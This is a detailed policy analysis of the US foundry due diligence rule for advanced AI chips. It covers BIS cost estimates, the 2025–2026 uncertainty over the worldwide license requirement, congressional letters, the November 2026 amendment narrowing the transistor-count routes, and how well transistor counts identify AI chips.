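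Authorized designers also have to give the foundry business information that approved designers can keep private, such as details of their owners and end users. Samsung and Intel both run foundries and design their own chips, so a start-up may be giving this information to a competitor. A confidentiality agreement can limit how the foundry uses it, but the start-up can't withhold it without losing its authorized status.

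The Bureau of Industry and Security did not analyze the effects on small companies, because the law requires such an analysis only for rules that an agency must propose before issuing. Without one, it is hard to know how many small designers depend on the transistor-count routes or have given up an order because of the presumption.

### Estimates of the cost

BIS called the burden of the reporting system "minimal" and published paperwork estimates for the whole rule. The table's hours for license applications are the number of applications multiplied by the 29.4 minutes that BIS allows for each form.

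| BIS estimate | Number | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2025: additional license applications a year | 375 | About 184 |
| January 2025: requests, reports and other submissions | 1,704 | 385 |
| April 2026: additional requests for advisory opinions | 75 | 38 |
| April 2026: additional approved designers | 20 | 385 |
| April 2026: additional electronic export filings | 100 | 5 |

The two January figures total about 569 hours. Even at $200 an hour, that would cost the industry less than $114,000 a year, which is hard to believe for a rule that affects nearly every advanced logic chip.

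The estimates leave out most of the likely costs. They cover the time needed to fill in and send documents, but not the engineering work of counting transistors, the legal advice, or the sales lost while a customer waits for a license. The paperwork estimates also look low. They average less than 14 minutes for each of the 1,704 submissions, although a foundry's quarterly report includes a form with 21 questions about the designer, some of which require searches of company records.

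The number of submissions also gives a rough idea of how many companies BIS expected to use the reporting system. If every submission were a quarterly report on one designer, there would be 426 pairs of foundries and authorized designers. BIS must have expected fewer pairs, because the total also includes applications to join the lists.

The Semiconductor Industry Association did not offer a competing estimate of the rule's cost. It gave industry-wide figures, such as the roughly 70 percent of revenue that comes from overseas customers, but none for the cost of an attestation or the number of orders affected. BIS's figures are almost certainly too low, but there appears to be no independent estimate to show by how much.

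### Delays and lost business

The best-documented problem is the slow handling of applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security had almost 15 months to set up the process before it postponed the designers' deadline in April 2026, partly to give itself more time.

S&P Global (2026) reported that some observers saw the extension as a tacit admission that the agency had fallen behind. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes the major chip designers, called on Congress to give the agencies in charge of economic security more staff and resources. He supported a proposed $215 million budget increase for BIS.

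Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department who is now at Akin Gump, viewed the extension more favorably. He told S&P Global that it let designers from allied countries keep their authorized status without worrying about the 180-day limit. The delay in approvals has so far done these designers little harm. But designers elsewhere have no temporary status, so their own performance figures are not accepted while they wait for approval.

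There is much less evidence of lost business. The association warned that foreign packagers would replace American-owned ones. It also warned, about chip controls in general, that customers would "design out" US chips by switching to parts free of US controls. Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a House hearing in April 2026 that a 20 percent cut in revenue would mean a 20 percent cut in research. That assumes companies always spend the same share of revenue on research, and it doesn't show how much revenue the foundry rule has cost anyone.

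TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in November 2026. This is a more concrete disruption, but it followed that month's amendment and does not confirm the predictions made in 2025. 이 reports fears that the amendment will also hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the amendment in a new docket, BIS-2026-0628.

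## The dispute over whether the rule was in force

From May 2025 to November 2026, foundries could not be sure how much of the foundry due diligence rule still applied to them. BIS never suspended the rule, but it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips. Without that requirement, a foundry could presume a chip was controlled and still ship it to much of the world without a license. In the summer of 2026, three senators and a House committee chairman pressed BIS to deal with the problem.

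### Why the presumption needs a license requirement

Note 1 sets out how a foundry should classify a chip. A chip classified as 3A090.a needs a license only for certain destinations and customers. In December 2024, these were most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. An independent designer in Singapore was in neither category, so a foundry could send it even an openly declared AI chip without a license.

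The AI Diffusion Rule, published one day before the foundry rule, extended the license requirement to every country through a paragraph of section 742.6 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the foundry rule that this paragraph "works in conjunction with" Note 1. The AI Diffusion Rule also gave the foreign direct product rule its worldwide scope. US jurisdiction over a die going from Taiwan to Singapore and the license requirement for it therefore both depended on the AI Diffusion Rule.

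Foundries arguably had a separate obligation anyway. BIS wrote in its explanation of the foundry rule that the rule itself "imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and packagers. The dates support this, since the worldwide requirement applied to foundries and packagers three and a half months before it was due to apply to other exporters. When BIS corrected the entry in February 2025, it described the license requirement as one "added in the January 16 IFR", meaning the foundry rule.

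The argument's weakness is that BIS put the requirement in the paragraph of section 742.6 that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. If BIS stopped enforcing that paragraph, it was unclear what would still apply to foundries.

### What BIS announced in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS said in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the agency, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS objected that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries, and promised to formally rescind and replace it.

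The press release did not mention the foundry rule, so Tom's Hardware was wrong to report in August 2026 that the administration had announced it would not enforce the "Foundry Due Diligence Rule". Alper, reporting for Reuters, more accurately described the announcement as a decision about another chip regulation that the foundry rule referred to.

Still, the announcement left it unclear whether the worldwide requirement applied to foundries. BIS had said the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May, but foundries had been under the worldwide requirement since January, so a cautious foundry could conclude that nothing had changed for it. However, the law firm Miller & Chevalier told clients that controls on AI chips would return to the "December 2024 status quo" after the rescission, when there was no worldwide requirement and no foundry rule. The firm was describing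 chip controls in general, so its advice doesn't show what lawyers were telling foundries.

BIS continued to treat the foundry rule as in force. Its April 2026 extension for authorized designers would have been pointless if Note 1 no longer mattered. But the extension shows only that BIS was maintaining the presumption and the lists, which it could do without enforcing the license requirement everywhere.

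The formal rescission took much longer than the announcement suggested. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the aim as rescinding "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, so foundries needed to know which portions would survive.

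### The AI Diffusion Rule was still law

At Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the May 2025 announcement. In January 2026, Commerce told the GAO that the press release had only begun the process of rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was complete. Commerce also argued that the decision not to enforce the rule merely informed the public how the agency would use its discretion.

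GAO rejected the second argument in its decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It concluded that a blanket policy of non-enforcement changed companies' rights and obligations in practice, so the policy counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act and Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it could take effect. GAO pointed out that Commerce had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which is hard to reconcile with the policy being a purely internal matter.

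The decision affected foundries, though it did not discuss them, because it confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". The law firm Pillsbury added that no legally valid action exempted companies from compliance. BIS had said it would not enforce section 742.6, while GAO, a congressional watchdog, said the section was still binding. GAO can't force an agency to enforce a rule, and BIS kept its policy.

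### The guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

The first official clarification concerned a different gap. Since 2023, a license requirement had covered D:5 and Macau companies operating abroad. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into section 742.6 and made it part of the worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether they could now sell those chips to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

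BIS answered on Sunday, 31 May 2026. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) called this a rare weekend release. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said the license requirement for such subsidiaries had continued to apply because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson told Quartz that BIS was clarifying requirements in place since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026). Until further notice, the agency allowed genuine data center operators to keep using the chips they already had.

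Warren and Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, did not accept that this was just a clarification. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, they argued that the agency's failure to update its regulations might have let advanced chips reach Chinese companies. BIS's guidance doesn't show whether any did, but the questions from exporters suggest that some of them had found the policy unclear.

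The guidance did not mention foundries. BIS kept the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. That reason did not apply to the worldwide requirement for foundries, which began in the same week as the rule. BIS also wrote that its policy of non-enforcement covered section 742.6 whenever the chips were not for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and it made no exception for shipments by foundries.

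Outside experts noticed the omission within days. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the guidance omitted due diligence by chip producers. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that front companies for Chinese firms could still order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

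On 17 June, BIS added a question and answer, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which confirmed only that the guidance also covered computers and other products containing 3A090.a chips. The original filename began with "fdd-faqs", and FDD is the usual abbreviation for the foundry due diligence rule. BIS later renamed the file "May-31-FAQ". The original name may mean that BIS had prepared answers about foundries and then dropped them. The filename alone would be thin evidence, since it could have been a mistake, but Politico reported on 23 June that something similar had happened, under the headline "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers".

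### Could a foundry ship dies to an unvetted designer?

Suppose that in August 2026 a foundry in Taiwan wanted to send bare dies to a designer in Singapore. The designer was neither approved nor authorized, and no approved packager had supplied a transistor count. The foundry could not use any of the three routes for overcoming the presumption, so it had to treat the dies as 3A090.a chips.

The text of the regulations required the foundry to have a license to ship this designer's chips, because Section 742.6 still covered every country and the ACM license exception was unavailable for them.

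BIS had said, however, that it was not enforcing the requirement for a customer like this one. Its clearest statement came in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS acknowledged there that section 742.6 "specifies a worldwide license requirement", but explained that it enforced this only for destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6 (another list of partner countries), and for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. BIS treated the UAE as a special case, keeping the requirement with exceptions for the government and approved companies.

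The table applies that policy to dies that a Taiwanese foundry had to presume were 3A090.a chips.

| Customer | License required by the regulations | BIS's stated policy in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer in Shanghai | Yes | Enforce |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Enforce |
| Independent designer in Singapore | Yes | Do not enforce |
| Singaporean front company buying for Huawei | Yes | Enforce, if the connection comes to light |

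The shipment to the independent designer was formally unlawful, but BIS had indicated that it would not penalize the foundry. This gave the foundry less protection than a license would have. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could have sought one until August 2031 for a shipment made in August 2026. BIS's public statements would have given the foundry a good defense, but few large companies would want to rely on that for a routine order.

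The last row is what the foundry rule was meant to prevent. Kessler testified in July 2026 that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. He was correct, but this didn't help a foundry that mistook the front company for an independent designer. The presumption is useful because it makes the foundry stop and get evidence even when it has no particular reason to be suspicious. If the foundry needs no license for an apparently independent customer, it has little reason to do so.

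The July rule also had a side effect on chip designers. BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, one of the groups whose designers can become authorized. A designer headquartered in the UAE now apparently passes the location test, and if the designer meets the other conditions, its foundry can accept its performance figures. BIS attached a footnote to the UAE's entry, but it limits a different license exception. BIS therefore seems to accept a UAE designer's figures for a chip while still requiring a license to send a chip above the limit to most companies in the UAE.

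### The letter from Senators Banks and Kim

Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Andy Kim wrote to Kessler on 8 June 2026, eight days after the guidance on subsidiaries. According to the Taipei Times, they asked BIS to directly address cases where subsidiaries of Chinese companies order custom chips from foundries. They warned that the gap would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing.

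The senators were right that BIS had not discussed foundry orders. But the guidance already required a license to send a controlled chip to a known Chinese subsidiary, and BIS had published nothing suspending the presumption that the chip was controlled. Both the license requirement and the presumption therefore applied to openly Chinese-owned customers. The larger gap was in coverage of the companies McGuire had described, whose Chinese connections a foundry might not find.

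BIS and TSMC did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report also ran in the Miami Herald.

### Senator Warren's letter

Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Kessler on 17 July, three days after he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. She complained that he had still not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. At the hearing, Young Kim, a Republican representative from California, had also raised possible loopholes involving foundries (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026).

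She argued that the foundry rule "does not itself require export licenses" and works only if BIS enforces the requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. By declining to enforce it, she wrote, the administration had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of what made it effective. Foundries could once again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

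Warren's argument went too far as an account of the law. BIS had written in January 2025 that the foundry rule did impose a license requirement, and GAO had found, at Warren's request, that section 742.6 was still in force. Her argument was strong on enforcement, though, because BIS had published its policy in the Federal Register three days earlier with no exception for foundries.

Warren also quoted press reporting that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of high-end chips to reach Beijing, but she named no shipment in her letter that had used the gap since May 2025. She drew a comparison with Huawei's earlier orders through Sophgo, which were for chips that TSMC made before the foundry rule existed.

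Most of the letter's practical value lay in its requests for records. Warren relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that, as the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) explained, requires Commerce to give information to the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee. She asked for six sets of records by 7 August:

- BIS's advice to companies on selling AI chips to Chinese-headquartered customers
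- its advice to foundries and packagers on whether they needed licenses
- license applications and decisions for chips under the foundry rule
- its advice to any company on whether that rule's license requirements remained in effect
- the foundries' quarterly reports and customer vetting forms
- every version of the June question-and-answer document, and any internal assessment of how the May 2025 decision affected foundries

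The license applications and quarterly reports would be the best evidence of what happened. If foundries had kept applying for licenses to ship to independent designers in places such as Singapore, they presumably thought the requirement still applied. A sharp drop in applications after May 2025 would suggest they thought it no longer did, though it could also mean that they had turned those customers away. Commerce does not appear to have published any of these records.

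### Representative Moolenaar's letter

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to Kessler on 6 August. He agreed with the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and thanked Kessler for the guidance on subsidiaries. But he was concerned that the decision had "created ambiguity" about whether foundries could export unpackaged dies to non-approved designers outside China without due diligence.

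Moolenaar's description was more careful than Warren's. He said that foundries might read the policy to mean the foundry rule had lost its force, or use it as an excuse if BIS later tried to penalize them, but he did not say that the rule had lost its force. Like Warren, he traced the problem to the fact that the worldwide requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule.

He proposed two solutions. BIS could issue guidance, like that of 31 May, confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to exports by foundries. Or it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers into section 744.23 of the EAR. Guidance would have been quicker, but it would have conflicted with what BIS had written in July, so BIS would have had to explain why foundries were an exception. A separate requirement would have ended the foundry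 rule's dependence on a rule that the administration rejected.

Moolenaar also asked for a staff briefing by 31 August on BIS's plans and on any cases where chips were diverted because a foundry had not followed the rule. The committee has not published an account of a briefing.

The House Select Committee on China's press release about the letter, *Moolenaar* (2026), is less reliable than the letter. The release's background section says that BIS folded the foundry controls into the AI Diffusion Rule in 2024 and that the Trump administration rescinded that rule in 2025. BIS issued the two rules separately, both in January 2025, and the AI Diffusion Rule was still on the books when the committee published the release.

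### What foundries did in the meantime

TSMC, Samsung and Intel do not appear to have said publicly whether they kept applying the worldwide requirement after May 2025. The best evidence is secondhand and comes from Moolenaar, who wrote that "to our knowledge", TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule since it took effect. He added that many in the industry already seemed to believe the requirement still applied to them.

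Moolenaar gave no source for either statement, and both helped his case, because BIS could more easily confirm a practice that companies already followed than impose a new one. They are still plausible, because TSMC was already under investigation for the Sophgo orders and had much more to lose from a second such case than from turning away a small, unknown designer. A foundry with less business to protect might have decided differently, and no public record rules that out.

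BIS does not appear to have issued the confirmation Moolenaar wanted, or any other public statement on foundries, between his letter and the end of October. Morrison Foerster described "a lack of clarity" since May 2025 about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid. The uncertainty lasted until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of the rule and set new license requirements.

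## The November 2026 amendment and the countries it affects

In November 2026, BIS changed both the presumption and the license requirement behind it. Foundries and packagers can no longer use a transistor count to clear a chip if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in certain countries. BIS also removed the worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a license. Both changes took effect on 19 November. Until then, the regulations had required licenses that BIS had said it would not insist on.

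### Which designers lose the transistor-count routes

Under the January 2025 rule, the designer's location didn't matter if the foundry or an approved packager supplied the transistor count. A foundry in Taiwan could make and package a phone processor for a Chinese company, attest that the chip had 12 billion transistors, and overcome the presumption.

According to 이, paragraphs b and c of Note 1 no longer apply if either the designer's location or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five added countries. A designer in Japan with a Malaysian parent can therefore no longer use these paragraphs, nor can a designer in Malaysia with a Japanese parent. Morrison Foerster reports that the change affects only designers that are neither approved nor authorized, so the designer in Japan can still be an authorized designer and use its own performance figures.

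In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead describes the affected designers as those "located in destinations which face a license requirement" for AI chips. The difference matters for Israel, which is in D:4 but which BIS exempts from the D:4 license requirement because it is also in A:6. An Israeli designer of chips for car cameras could still rely on the transistor count under the summary, but not under a literal reading of the country groups. The summary's version makes more sense, but an Israeli company would want BIS to confirm it in writing, since the company cannot become an authorized designer and would otherwise need approval.

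US ownership does not seem to preserve a company's access to the transistor-count routes. In its summary, BIS exempts companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent from the license requirement for the five countries, but it mentions no exception for the transistor-count routes. A US-owned designer in Malaysia therefore can't safely rely on a transistor count to clear its chips. BIS may not have intended this, because it says it wants oversight of companies "headquartered in certain countries".

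The table shows what evidence a foundry can still use. It assumes that the designer and its ultimate parent are in the same place.

| Location | Designer's own figures | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country | Accepted if the designer is approved or authorized | Accepted |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Accepted if approved | Not accepted |
| A D:1 or D:4 country that faces the license requirement and is not in D:5 | Accepted if approved | Not accepted |
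| China or another D:5 country | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Elsewhere, such as the Philippines | Accepted if approved | Accepted |

The amendment leaves only the designer's route open for Singapore. Designers headquartered in China have no route, because BIS doesn't let them become approved or authorized. If a Chinese company designs a car chip with 2 billion transistors and has it made abroad at 16 nanometers or below, the foundry must now treat it as a 3A090.a chip and needs a license to ship it to the company anywhere in the world.

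This probably affects more trade than the change for the five added countries, because many Chinese designers depend on foreign foundries. It would also explain why TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers that month.

### What happened to the license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the worldwide license requirement with a list of destinations. The list includes the countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 to which exports needed a license before the AI Diffusion Rule, plus the five new ones. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If BIS follows the description in its summary, designers in a new country would lose the transistor-count routes when it is designated.

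For the five added countries, exporters don't need a license to ship to a company with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, as long as they file certain reports. Intel should therefore be able to keep sending AI chips to its own packaging plants in Malaysia without a license.

The rescission applies from 19 November and does not by itself excuse earlier shipments. BIS writes in its summary that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". A foundry that shipped chips to Singapore without a license in 2026 could cite this statement if a later administration questioned the shipments. However, the statement is hard to reconcile with the February 2025 correction, in which BIS told foundries that the worldwide requirement already applied to them.

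ACM, the license exception for manufacturing, is still in effect. AIA, the exception for 18 allies and partners, has almost certainly ended, because BIS removed most of the rule that created it. AIA is also unnecessary now, since none of the 18 is on the new list of destinations that require a license.

ACM now matters more for shipments to the five added countries, three of which are home to an approved packager. For example, an approved designer in Taiwan might want a private company in Malaysia to package its AI accelerator. Sending the dies there now requires a license, but the foundry can use ACM instead if BIS has kept the exception's January 2025 conditions.

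The amendment gave companies little time to adjust. It has a conditional 30-day savings clause for shipments already on their way, but making an advanced chip takes months. A foundry that started a wafer for a Singaporean designer in September would finish it under the new rules.

### Three designers before and after

The single-die laptop processor from the earlier example has a TPP of 600, far below every performance limit, and 25 billion transistors by the area method. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes and packages it for three designers that are not on the approved list, and delivers the finished chips to each designer in its own country.

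| Designer | Until 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent company in Singapore | The count clears the chip; no license | The count no longer clears it; license needed |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US company | The count clears the chip; no license | The count apparently no longer clears it; no license if the exporter files reports |
| Independent company in South Korea | The designer's figures or the count clears the chip; no license | No change |

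The foundry used to be able to ship the Singaporean company's chip after attesting that it had 25 billion transistors. Now neither that attestation nor even an accurate datasheet from the designer has any effect, so the foundry has to apply for a license to deliver an ordinary laptop processor. The designer can avoid this only by applying for approval.

The two-die version of the processor never met the count limit, so it already required a license. BIS had not been enforcing that requirement, but under the amendment it intends to.

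The Malaysian subsidiary can no longer use the count either, because it is located in Malaysia. But since its parent is American, the foundry can still ship it the chip without a license. The foundry has to file a report instead, which is a much smaller burden. If the subsidiary stocks the chips and later sells them to a Thai laptop maker, it can classify them by their actual performance, since only foundries and packagers have to make the presumption. If the foundry ships directly to the Thai buyer, it needs a license unless that buyer also has a US parent. A subsidiary whose parent is an approved designer might avoid these requirements by using the parent's status, though BIS has never said whether an entry on the list covers subsidiaries.

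The South Korean company can still use every route it had. It qualifies as an authorized designer, so the foundry can rely on its figures for both the one-die and two-die versions. The company did not need to apply for approval by 19 November because the Bureau of Industry and Security had postponed that requirement until after 31 December. If its authorized status later expires, the one-die chip will still pass based on the count, but the two-die chip will not.

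However, the presumption no longer matters much for deliveries within South Korea. The country is not on the list of destinations, so a foundry can send even an openly declared AI accelerator to an independent Korean start-up without a license. Before the amendment, the text of the regulations required a license or an exception such as AIA for that shipment. The start-up's status now matters mainly when its chips go elsewhere, for example to a packager in Malaysia or a customer in Thailand.

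### Countries outside the list

BIS chose particular countries instead of adopting either of the worldwide solutions Moolenaar proposed in August. The presumption has little effect outside those countries.

The Philippines, for example, is neither in the restricted D groups nor among the five. A foundry can still clear a Philippine designer's chip with a transistor count. If the count is too high, the foundry can treat the chip as a 3A090.a chip and ship it to the Philippines without a license, as long as the customer has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau and the foundry doesn't know the chip is going on to a restricted destination. A Chinese company that once would have set up a front in Singapore could do so in Manila instead. Commerce could then designate the Philippines, but it would first have to discover the front company.

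BIS calls the requirement for the five countries "destination-based", which may create another opening. If the requirement depends on where the chips are delivered, a Singaporean designer could have its foundry in Taiwan deliver chips to a buyer in Japan without a license, even though nobody can overcome the presumption for those chips. This fits badly with BIS's stated aim of overseeing companies that use chip factories in third countries. The foundry would still need a license if it knew that the chips were continuing to Singapore.

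To comply with the new controls, foreign foundries must also check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary. This goes further than the tests in Note 1, which cover only the ultimate parent. However, the check works only if the foundry can find the owner, which front companies are set up to make difficult.

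### Commerce's reasons

BIS said all five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but its summary doesn't explain why for each one. The concern about Singapore and Malaysia is easy to trace. Megaspeed, the company under criminal investigation in the United States, is Singaporean, and in October 2026 it was building a large data center in Malaysia. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) includes a photograph of the data center. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious.

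BIS says it narrowed the routes because the government needs "critical oversight" of companies in these countries that have advanced chips made elsewhere. The change is meant to stop a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, split a design so that each chip stays below the transistor limit, and order the chips from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. A design with 80 billion transistors could become four chips of 20 billion each, all of which would have passed the transistor-count test. BIS has not said whether it found anyone doing this after the test became available in January 2025.

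Most of the rule deals with another way around the controls, in which Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that some companies have 90 days to comply.

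The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on Sunday, 15 November, in a press release that covered only remote access and left out the foundry changes, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order tells agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) BIS also said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is a strange thing for BIS to say about its own regulation, and it leaves some doubt about which officials will interpret the unclear parts.

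Events at Nvidia may have brought the rule's date forward, but they are unlikely to have prompted a change this technical. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as the company's chief executive. 이 likewise presents the narrowed routes as a result of the scandal. But lawmakers had been asking BIS to deal with foundry orders since June, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited".

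### Reactions to the narrowed routes

Few people outside the chip industry seem to have reacted to the change in Note 1. The clearest concern has come from South Korea, where 이 reported fears for Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers. 이 calls the packager's count a "fast track" that let chip companies handle orders from designers in third countries quickly.

The fear is reasonable, though it concerns these companies' foreign customers, not Korean designers. A packager such as Nepes or LB Semicon remains approved, but its approval no longer helps with orders from unlisted designers in Singapore or China. Samsung loses this business too, because it can no longer give a count for these orders either as a foundry that packages its own dies or as an approved packager. There appears to be no public estimate of how many orders are affected. Korean companies could also gain a little if designers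 move their headquarters to South Korea to become authorized.

The law firm Morrison Foerster advised designers, foundries and packagers to promptly assess how the change affects their customer checks and contracts. It also said that some parts of the rule were not generally expected and would have major implications for many industries, but it did not single out Note 1.

In Congress, Moolenaar welcomed the rule on the day BIS filed it for publication. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step" and said that the most advanced American chips were not for sale to China. His statement concerned the remote-access controls. It did not mention foundries, the subject of his letter three months earlier, so it is weak evidence that he considers the foundry problem solved.

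The amendment also does not satisfy Senator Warren's request for records, because it applies from 19 November 2026 and provides no information about what foundries shipped before then.

### Reactions to the new country licenses

Singapore's government responded within a day. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reported that a spokesperson called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Officials were talking to US authorities about the measure.

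Singapore has good reason to reply carefully. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Commerce would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Companies involved in evasion could end up on the Entity List.

Data centers have dominated the discussion in the region. Garekar wrote that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom, which has relied partly on Chinese customers. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) expected the restrictions to harm the region's reputation and its plans for AI, but the article also presented the restrictions as a chance to strengthen local oversight. Better oversight might eventually persuade Washington to remove a country from the list, although BIS's summary gives no test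 for removal.

In Malaysia, The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) described the measure as part of an effort to keep sensitive technology from countries of concern. Two days later, the newspaper's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and more support for companies dealing with the stricter licensing.

Two rules combine to affect a Malaysian chip designer. Its foundry can no longer rely on the transistor count, so it may have to presume that a small processor is an AI chip. The foundry then needs a license to deliver the chip to Malaysia, which is on the list of destinations. This combination can affect a company that has never designed an AI chip, but it has been largely absent from the debate about data centers.

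### Comments until January 2027

BIS issued the amendment as an interim final rule, so it is already in force, and the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Companies could use their comments to ask whether US-owned designers in the five countries lose the transistor count, whether Israeli designers keep it, and what foundries should do with wafers they started before 19 November.

A Taiwanese designer with a Singaporean parent needs to apply for approval to stay authorized after 31 December. That date falls almost three weeks before the comment period closes, so the designer has to decide whether to apply without knowing whether BIS will change anything in response to comments.

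## Whether transistor counts and attestations can expose a disguised AI chip

BIS treats a low transistor count as good evidence that a chip is not an advanced AI chip. Published transistor counts only partly support this. The largest AI chips exceed the limits several times over, but Google has trained large AI models on a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors, and a laptop processor can have three times that number. Outsiders have a harder time testing attestations, because BIS has published nothing about the ones it has checked.

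### Real chips against the limits

The TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 665.61 square millimeters, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. A die that size has more than 30 billion transistors if its average density is over 45 million per square millimeter, and more than 50 billion if it is over 75 million.

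The reference site WikiChip estimates that TSMC's 7-nanometer process, which was used to make the die, fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimeter, so the area method gives about 61 billion, twice the current limit. The true count is probably much lower, because other 7-nanometer AI chips are less dense. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters, or 66 million per square millimeter. Google's TPU v4 has 22 billion on a die of under 600 square millimeters, or at least 37 million per square millimeter. At those densities, Huawei's die would have between 24 and 44 billion transistors.

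That range shows a weakness in Red Flag 19, the older warning sign for packages with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that asked its customer for the transistor count could have received an honest answer below the threshold.

The table compares six chips with the 30 billion transistor limit, the higher limits for packages without HBM (35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029) and the old red flag at 50 billion. The true counts come from the chips' makers, except for the Ascend's.

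| Chip | HBM | TPP | Meets 3A090.a limits | Count by area | True count | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Yes | 5,120 | Yes | 61 billion | 24–44 billion (estimate) | Over 50 billion by area; true count possibly under 30 billion |
| Nvidia B300 | Yes | 54,000 | Yes | Over 208 billion | 208 billion | Over every limit |
| Google TPU v4 | Yes | 4,400 | Yes | Up to 55 billion | 22 billion | Over 30 billion by area; true count under every limit |
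| Nvidia L4 | No | 1,940 | Yes | Over 36 billion | 36 billion | True count over 35 billion but under 40 billion |
| Phone-sized die at 3 nanometers | No | A few hundred | No | 31 billion | Lower | Just over 30 billion by area |
| Apple M3 Max laptop processor | No | Probably under 1,000 | No | Over 92 billion | 92 billion | Over every limit |

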